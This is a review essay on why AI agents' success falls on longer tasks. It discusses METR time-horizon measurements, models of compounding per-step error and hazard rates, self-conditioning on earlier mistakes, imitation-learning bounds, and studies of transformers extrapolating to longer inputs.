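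By September METR was also relying on other tests. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a broader update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

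### What the horizon says about novelty

Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions, and a program can score them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also needs automatic scoring, so these are the easiest kinds of task for developers to train models on in bulk.

The models probably did not just memorise solutions. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and Kwa and colleagues tested models on a small set of changes to METR's own code that the models could not have seen. The models' success rates were consistent with how long outside contractors took to make the same changes. But as with the hidden ARC puzzles, a private task can still be of a well-practised type. A model might complete an eight-hour programming task by only recombining familiar operations, and its horizon would be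 the same as if the task had required a new method.

In the same experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's timed professionals are closer to the contractors, because they start each task without prior context. The task is more novel to them than to most people who do such work for a living. A task at the limit of a two-hour horizon might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

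To bring their analysis closer to ordinary work, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits the use of some resource, or takes place in an environment that changes on its own. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, and struggled most when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. But performance improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones.

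This is moderately good evidence against the view that progress is confined to tidy problems, but it is limited because even the messiest tasks in the suite are scored automatically. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic for us to learn much from the graph about replacing human workers. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, including that none involves another agent and few penalize mistakes. METR has also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it.

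METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to benchmarks in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, often with less reliable data. The trends were again roughly exponential, but the horizons differed widely. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. So a model has a time horizon only relative to a particular collection of tasks.

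Results from inside AI companies show the same unevenness within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In these figures, the kind of work makes a bigger difference than a doubling of task length, with rates ranging from 25% for code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

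Naam calculates from such data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and unclear requests. He concludes that the benchmark overstates real ability many times over. Some of this gap must arise because a company's researchers know their own projects and work faster than METR's professionals would. His ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google also compare the company figures with horizons that METR never measured, which were extrapolated from another index. The benchmark still seems to overstate real ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

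In METR's November update, models also did poorly on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations they asked models to design useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Long chains of easy steps

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents often have the skills to do each step of a task but fail to carry out the steps in sequence. The failed runs that Kwa and colleagues reviewed partly support this. Of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, 12 failed because the model repeated an action that had already failed, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of those 32 runs.

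METR's longer tasks usually contain harder steps as well, so they cannot show how length alone affects whether a model succeeds. A long list of unrelated problems would not show this either, because it is only many short tasks. A better test would keep the steps easy and make each one depend on the one before.

*R-Horizon* (2025) chains existing mathematics problems together by rewriting a number in the second problem in terms of the answer to the first. For example, if the first answer is 12, a 20 in the second problem becomes "the first answer plus 8". A chain counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct. If chaining added no difficulty, accuracy on the chain would be the product of the accuracies on the separate problems, so any shortfall is due to the chaining.

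DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of problems from the 2025 AIME when they came one at a time. If chaining the problems added no difficulty, it would solve all five in a chain about 51% of the time (0.873⁵), but it did so only 24.6% of the time. *R-Horizon* attributes much of this gap to models reasoning well only up to a certain length and dividing their effort badly between the problems.

Compared with reinforcement learning on single problems, reinforcement learning on chained problems raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on pairs of problems from the 2024 AIME and by 7.5 points on single problems from the same competition. The gain on pairs is less surprising, because the test had the same format as the training. The gain on single problems suggests that the model learned something more general about managing a long solution. But the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 7.5 points is about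 two problems, and the result would be more convincing on a larger set.

*LongCoT* (2026) is a harder test of the same kind. Its 2,500 problems come from mathematics, chemistry, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short statement and an answer that a program can check, but the solution requires many interdependent steps, which take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens to write out. Leading models can do each step in isolation, but at the benchmark's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Both companies have released stronger models since, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

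The LongCoT scores are still strikingly low next to GPT-5.2's time horizon of about 6 hours. This is probably partly because a model in METR's harness can run its code, see an error message, try again and save intermediate results in files, whereas in LongCoT it has to keep track of everything in its own written reasoning. A model can also score below 10% even if the steps aren't hard and it doesn't get worse as it goes on. With a step accuracy of 96%, it would complete a chain of 60 dependent steps correctly only about 9% of the time.

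## How errors accumulate over many steps

A step accuracy of 96% leads to only 9% success over 60 dependent steps because the probabilities multiply. In general, a model with step accuracy p completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. Its horizon length H is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

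At a success rate of s = 0.5, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. When the step accuracy p is close to 1, the horizon H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of single steps understate progress. Raising step accuracy from 99.3% to 99.65% looks negligible, but it doubles the horizon from about 100 steps to about 200. Yann LeCun drew a pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The formula is compatible with either view because it doesn't limit how close step accuracy can get to 100%.

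The calculation assumes that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the whole task. The last assumption is clearly wrong for reasoning models, which can reread their work and correct it. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the effective step accuracy is 99.9% and the horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. A model could therefore get a much longer horizon just by noticing its mistakes more often. These figures somewhat overstate the gain, since checking takes extra steps that can also go wrong.

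### The half-life model

Most real tasks don't come with an agreed list of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord avoids this problem by using human working time instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work that a person would need for the task. This chance, given that the agent hasn't failed already, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with the task's length t:

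P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. He also found that the exponential curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one fewer parameter.

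Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from the constant-hazard prediction. On METR's original suite, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to METR's announcement as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The 80% horizon was 0.09 times the 50% horizon. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

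### What the gap between the horizons suggests

One explanation is that the risk of failure, or hazard, declines as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ). The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls with time if κ is below 1. He got values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, because its κ was similar to those of other models. A κ of 0.6 implies a ratio of about 0.15 between the two horizons, but Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 would need a κ of about 0.48.

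But a falling curve of this kind can also arise when the hazard is constant within every task, if some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 37 minutes on half of its tasks and 750 hours on the rest. Its 80% and 50% horizons would be about 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, matching those of Opus 4.5. Nearly all the long tasks it completes would be of the safer kind, so it would appear to become more reliable as it goes on. These half-lives are made up, but tasks of equal length do seem to differ a lot in risk, since GPT-5 mostly either succeeds on nearly every attempt at a task near its horizon or fails on nearly every one.

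Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows how general it is. Whenever METR's logistic curve gives an 80% horizon of at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve, and so does some mixture of tasks with rising hazards. The shape of the curve therefore can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

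Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs both succeed on a task of length t as often as one run succeeds on a task of length 2t. The length at which four runs all succeed half the time should then be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, it was only about 2.3 times shorter, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao's own analysis found evidence of a rising hazard for the five leading models on the original suite, and no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model.

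This evidence is weak because it depends on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data. It also disappears on METR's newer suite when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Even if the effect is real, it might only mean that longer tasks are harder per minute. The negative point is much firmer because it follows from standard results in survival analysis.

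Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is probably an artefact of the curve fitting. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by assuming that Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Errors in the human completion times also tend to lower the 80% horizon. METR published the figures for Opus 4.5 before it fixed a regularisation mistake that had made every curve slightly too flat.

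Researchers disagree about whether an 80% horizon should describe a typical task of a given length or the average over all such tasks. According to Zhao, Moss (2026) found in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that this choice changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

The ratio of 0.09 mostly suggests that Opus 4.5 was very good at some long tasks and unreliable on some short ones. Researchers need to run the same task at several lengths to learn how the risk changes *within* a task.

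### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no outside knowledge and no planning, because the model is given each step and only has to carry it out. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 25 and "coach" is 31, the total after both words is 56.

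The researchers tested open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted considerably longer, although the task required no extra knowledge. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, so most of the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

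Under the formula, a 15-turn horizon corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, but actual accuracy started close to 100% and fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't simply earlier errors being carried forward.

Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because the models saw their own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate with the same kind of history, but their accuracy also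 fell as the researchers planted more errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict the most likely next piece of text. If a transcript is full of wrong totals, another wrong total is a plausible continuation. This would also explain why making the models larger didn't help, since larger models are better at continuing a pattern.

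Self-conditioning violates the formula's assumption of independent errors. An early mistake lowers p for the rest of the task, so the model fails sooner than its initial accuracy would suggest.

The effect disappeared when the researchers let the Qwen3 models reason before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma3 models to work step by step didn't remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to get the right answer rather than continue the text in front of it. Alternatively, the thinking models may have been protected because the software deleted their earlier reasoning after each turn. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, and they could presumably recompute the total because all the words were still in the conversation. A model couldn't do this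 in a task where its own earlier output is the only record of the current state.

In another version of the task, models received many words at once and had to give only the final total. The researchers searched for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in a single turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
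| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without written reasoning | 6 or fewer |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100 steps. The numbers are rough because the leading models made only 20 to 50 attempts each, but the difference between reasoning and not reasoning is far too large to be noise. None of these models is newer than 2025.

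A running sum is an artificial task, and a list doesn't have to be added up in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the single-turn test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and got a similar pattern. They also read annotated failures from three benchmarks for agents. By their estimate, between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, involved something like self-conditioning, such as repeating an earlier mistake in a loop. This is suggestive, but such failures are hard to classify, and an agent may repeat a failed action simply because it can't find a better one.

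### Later tests and attempts at repair

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. The model had to number each record, process it and say whether it had appeared before. Serval scored several parts of each answer separately. Without interference, the model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's earlier output by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected itself. When Serval added a reminder of the true count before every later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

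This supports the idea that models rely heavily on what they have already written, but it isn't a full replication of self-conditioning, because counting on from a wrong number is a correct update and is what the instructions asked for. Serval also turned thinking off, so the result doesn't test whether thinking helps.

The same experiment is better evidence that the hazard can rise for reasons other than earlier errors. The rate of errors in recognising repeated records rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, though this left very few errors to compare. At later steps, the conversation is longer, there are more records to remember and repeats are further apart, and the design can't separate these causes.

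*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. A model computed MD5, a standard algorithm that produces a digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on earlier ones. A single wrong bit would ruin the output, and completing such a chain even half the time requires an effective step accuracy of about 99.65%. Pai and Xian present the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. However, they made the arithmetic reliable by sampling answers repeatedly and comparing them, so the result partly shows the benefit of error correction.

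Some kinds of checking help little. When Sinha and colleagues prompted models to recheck the whole running total at each turn, Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of room in their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers also helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, because its context contained fewer of its own mistakes, but this is possible only if the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

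*LEAD* (2026) reports that on long puzzles, splitting the task into isolated steps matters more than just shortening the context. But when steps are completely isolated, the model is given only one at a time and has little chance of detecting an earlier error. LEAD's method therefore looks a few steps ahead and combines overlapping predictions to check each step more than once.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

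Robotics researchers encountered a version of this problem long before language models could reason. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, who stays near the middle of the lane. A small error moves the car towards the edge, where the recordings never show what to do. The car is then more likely to make another error, which takes it further from its training data.

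*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the expected cost that errors add when a learner imitates an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner's error rate is ε in situations that the expert reaches. At each step, the learner has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path. In the worst case, it never returns and incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Leaving at the first step then adds a cost of T, leaving at the second adds T − 1, and so on. Multiplying each cost by ε and adding them up gives about εT²/2, which is within the paper's bound of εT². With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound is 10. If errors didn't lead to further errors, the expected added cost would be only 0.1.

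The remedy is to train the learner on situations it gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner adds those corrections to its training data. The bound becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most extra loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If mistakes are easy to undo, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But if a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

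Later work is more favourable to plain copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses copying with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models. It shows that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the number of steps, T, provided that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour, the total reward is bounded, and the complexity of what the learner has to learn doesn't grow with T. A demonstration with T steps contains T examples, so if the same rule applies at every step, longer demonstrations can lower the error rate enough to make up for the greater length. The 2010 bound is still correct for a *given* error rate, but it doesn't imply that copying must fail on long tasks.

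The analogy with language models is fairly close. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text written mostly by people, and published solutions rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. When the model solves a problem, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on its own attempts, and rewards those that recover from a mistake and reach the right answer. This resembles DAgger, except that no expert provides the correct next step.

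That is a plausible reason why thinking models resisted the planted errors, but it is unproven because Sinha and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of deleting earlier reasoning. The worst case in Ross and Bagnell's analysis matters less when a model can recompute the answer than when an agent deletes a file or sends an email, which it can't undo by rereading its work.

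### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

These distinctions were central to an argument over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The paper tested pairs of models with and without thinking, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles that could be made gradually larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and taking groups of people across a river.

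On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models were ahead. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues also found that as the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the thinking models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. They concluded that thinking delays the collapse but doesn't remove the underlying limitation.

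*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributes the models' failures to the tests. It argues that some answers were too long for the models to write out. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. The reply also points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, such as those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and that the automatic scoring counted the models as wrong for not finding one.

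Including unsolvable puzzles was clearly a mistake, and scores on them should be ignored. Output limits explain less, because listing the moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes only about 10,000 tokens. A failure on that puzzle must have another cause, unless the model ran out of tokens while reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models failed because of errors in execution. The models could evidently produce the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong. In that case, the formula predicts a sudden collapse even if accuracy per move stays constant, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of success. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve the puzzle about 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12.

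Shojaee and colleagues reported that models' performance on the Tower of Hanoi still collapsed when the prompt included the algorithm, and took this as a further sign of weak reasoning. The result fits at least as well with the explanation that models make errors in carrying out the steps, since giving a model an algorithm it can already produce would do little to prevent those errors.

Execution errors don't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, yet failed a solvable river puzzle that takes only 11. Each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, whereas the river puzzle requires searching among moves that may lead to a dead end. The model may also have seen far fewer worked examples of the river puzzle in training. It probably failed because of poor planning or because the puzzle was unfamiliar, and higher step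 accuracy alone wouldn't fix either problem.

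## Running a learned procedure for longer than in training

The formulas for accumulating errors assume that a model follows the right procedure and sometimes makes a mistake. But a model may have learned a procedure that works only at the lengths it was trained on. It will then fail on longer problems even though every step is familiar. Most research on length extrapolation uses small networks and simple tasks, such as copying strings or adding numbers.

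### Why familiar steps fail at unfamiliar lengths

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention combines information from the tokens so far. Most transformers also have a position encoding, which marks where each token stands in the sequence. In the simplest version, the network learns a separate vector for each position. If no training example is longer than 50 tokens, the network never learns to use the vector for position 51, so its effect is arbitrary. Researchers can avoid this by placing short examples at random points in a longer window, so that training covers every position. However, two related tokens may still be further apart in the test than in training.

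A network may also learn a rule that fits only short cases. *Recursive Decoding* (2022) describes an example from gSCAN, a benchmark in which a model converts written instructions into moves on a grid. Models had learned a bias against repeating the same move many times in a row. This did no harm in training, where such repetition didn't occur, but it led to wrong answers on longer routes.

The fixed number of layers is a more basic obstacle. Suppose a model has to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a task known as parity. The obvious method is to go through the string and flip a running answer at each 1. A string of 100 digits can require 100 updates in sequence, more than a network with 8 layers can do before it outputs its next token. The model may still learn another method that works up to a certain length, but there is no reason to expect it to work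 beyond that.

### Which tasks should extrapolate

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict on which tasks transformers will extrapolate to longer inputs. They used RASP-L, a small programming language without loops or branching, in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to extrapolate if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires the training data to be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

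Counting from one number to another meets these conditions. To produce the next token, the program looks up the last number written and the final number, stops if they are equal, and otherwise adds one. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer on counts of up to 50 numbers, and it then counted sequences of 100 almost perfectly. The training sequences started and ended at random points between 0 and 155, so training had covered the individual additions and only the length was new. They knew of no such program for parity, and ordinary transformers did not extrapolate to longer inputs on that task.

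The conjecture had a gap, because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) closed much of this gap with a related language, C-RASP. Its programs count how many earlier positions meet a condition, then add, subtract or compare the counts. The programs can use position only in limited ways, such as looking at nearby tokens or at every second token.

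A C-RASP program can decide whether a string of any length has more 1s than 0s by counting each and comparing the totals. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Intuitively, parity is hard for attention because attention takes weighted averages. Changing one digit in a string of 1,000 moves the average by a thousandth but reverses the answer.

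Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that chooses nearly the simplest transformer that fits the training inputs perfectly, by a particular measure of complexity. If a C-RASP program solves the task and the training inputs are long enough, the learner's solution will also be correct on inputs twice as long. This is because the measure of complexity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each incorrect one gives a wrong answer at some length, so sufficiently long training inputs rule them all out.

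Huang and colleagues then trained real transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them up to length 150. They had found programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers extrapolated on the 13 but not the other four. This is impressive for a theory of an idealised learner, but the theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. It also covers only absolute position encodings or none, whereas Llama and many other language models use a rotary encoding. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn, since a large network initially mixes many computations chaotically.

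The theory's implications for reasoning models are less clear. A model that writes down the running answer after each digit no longer has to fit the whole loop into its layers, because every new token gives it another pass through them. But it still has to find the next digit in the input, which the theory suggests can also be hard. If no symbol in a string repeats, a model can copy the string by finding the symbol it has just written and producing the one that followed it. This method is ambiguous when symbols repeat, and Huang and colleagues prove that copying arbitrary strings is outside the class of tasks their theorem covers.

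### The shortest-path study

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could handle other maps separately from whether they could handle longer paths. The researchers made grid maps with some streets blocked and trained 8-layer transformers from scratch. The models first learned which points connect from 10 million random walks over all the maps, including the test maps. After this stage they always produced valid routes but never the shortest one. The researchers then fine-tuned them on shortest paths of up to 20 moves on a single map with 2,000 points. Given a start and an end, a model had to write the moves (north, south, east or west) without reasoning first.

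The models succeeded more than 90% of the time on maps where they had not been trained on shortest paths, as long as the paths had at most 20 moves. They had apparently learned something more general than a list of routes. Tong and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the remaining distance to the goal from a model's internal state. On a new map, it identified the correct distance range out of ten up to 86% of the time, which fits a strategy of moving to whichever neighbouring point is closer to the goal.

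The models did much worse on longer paths. One possible reason is that longer paths contain more parts that could be difficult, which Tong and colleagues call hardness accumulation. The other is that a model can solve each part but can't reliably produce the whole, which they call recursive instability. To distinguish between these two reasons, they split each long path into two parts of at most 20 moves and gave the model each part as a separate problem.

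| | Paths of 21–30 moves | Paths of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the whole path | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Solved both parts separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Solved the whole path, when it could solve both parts | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The parts became only slightly harder. If the last row had stayed at 81.1%, the model would have solved about 71% of the longer paths instead of 53%. Assuming constant accuracy per step gives a similar figure: if 77.4% is the success rate for a typical path of 25 moves, a path of 35 moves should succeed about 70% of the time. So most of the drop comes from something that gets worse with length, as Tong and colleagues conclude.

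"Recursive instability" names this result more than it explains it. The model might start making errors after the twentieth move, or it might choose bad moves from the start because it was never trained on goals more than 20 moves away. The comparison with separate parts can't distinguish these two explanations, because each part also has a nearby goal.

Of the several repairs Tong and colleagues tried, adding a few slightly longer examples to the training data worked best. Success on paths of 30 moves rose to nearly 90% when about 1% of the training data consisted of paths of, for example, 32 or 34 moves. Paths of 22 or 24 moves helped little, even at 12% of the data, and paths of 80 moves made performance worse. Adding slightly longer examples is useful to a developer who knows how long the real problems will be. But it works by bringing the test length inside the training range, so the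 model still isn't extrapolating very far.

Reinforcement learning did not help. The researchers trained models for up to 20 passes through the data, rewarding them only for valid shortest paths. Models fine-tuned on correct answers got worse after too many passes, while those trained with reinforcement learning stayed stable but never beat the best fine-tuned model. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helps most when a good answer is hard to produce and easy to check, whereas here producing one is nearly as easy as checking it. However, the reinforcement learning used the same short paths, and the models had to answer immediately, so they couldn't learn to reason at greater length. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reinforcement learning on longer problems.

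Extra computation at test time helped somewhat. Tong and colleagues sampled ten routes and took either the most common or the shortest. Taking the shortest raised success rates, but the rates still fell in much the same way as length increased.

For transfer to new maps, the variety of the training problems mattered most. With a small, fixed amount of data, models reached 94% success when every example was a different problem and 82% when there were fewer problems with 32 solutions each. Including more of the map's points also helped. Pairing each starting point with many more destinations raised success from 8% to 29% when the training problems used 4% of the points, and from 47% to 91% when they used 32%. Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 physics word problems. Covering more combinations of operations raised accuracy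 from 68% to 77%, while giving ten solutions per problem raised it only to 70%.

### The Countdown study

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with five and six.

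| Numbers in the puzzle | Pass@32, 1.5B model | Pass@32, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (trained) | 100% | 100% |
| 4 (trained) | 94% | 98% |
| 5 (new) | 68% | 75% |
| 6 (new) | 41% | 45% |

The scores on five numbers were well above those of the base model. They are somewhat inflated, because Park and colleagues discarded unstable training runs and, for the 7B model, used the checkpoint from just before the training reward declined.

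The researchers also tested puzzles of a familiar length that needed a new arrangement of operations. They removed every puzzle built on A/B + C from the training data, including its four-number extensions. The base model could already write expressions of this form but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. By training on the other puzzles, it learned to use the missing forms correctly.

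The models consistently did best when an expression divided evenly, as in (A + B)/(C + D), and worst on "right-heavy" trees such as A/(B − C/D), where most of the expression comes after the main operation. When the 1.5B model's final answer had division at the top of the tree, it was correct 88% of the time for even trees, 77% for left-heavy ones and 61% for right-heavy ones. Park and colleagues attribute this to a lookahead bottleneck, because the model has to write "A divided by" before writing the divisor.

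The problem seems to shrink as models get larger. For the 7B model, the same three figures were 91%, 83% and 80%, and with subtraction at the top it did slightly better on right-heavy trees than on left-heavy ones. Park and colleagues also looked at a 32-billion-parameter model that writes formal proofs. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of its fine-tuning data but 29% of the proofs it wrote on the same problems after reinforcement learning. The drop fits their explanation, but they had no access to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so other differences could account for the change.

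Park and colleagues conclude that the main source of difficulty is a problem's structure rather than its length. I think their results support a weaker claim. Structure matters a lot among puzzles of the same size, but going from four numbers to six still cut pass@32 by more than half.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies differ less in their results than in their conclusions. The shortest-path models solved 77% and 53% of the longer problems in a single attempt, while the Countdown models solved 68% to 75% and 41% to 45% in 32 attempts. Tong and colleagues call their result a failure because they compare it with near-perfect performance on short paths, whereas Park and colleagues call theirs a success because they compare it with the base model. The two teams also judge reinforcement learning against different baselines, so it can improve on a base model in one study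 and fall short of the best fine-tuned model in the other.

The Countdown and shortest-path experiments also differ in several ways. A Countdown model can write out trial calculations, check them against the target and try again, and Park and colleagues allowed more tokens for larger puzzles. The shortest-path models had to commit to each move immediately. The Qwen models' pretraining also contained a great deal of arithmetic, surely including sums with five or six numbers, so these lengths were new only relative to the reinforcement learning. And a six-number puzzle needs only five operations, far fewer than 40 moves. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but being able to check an answer and try again is probably the most important, since it lets a model recover from a bad first guess.

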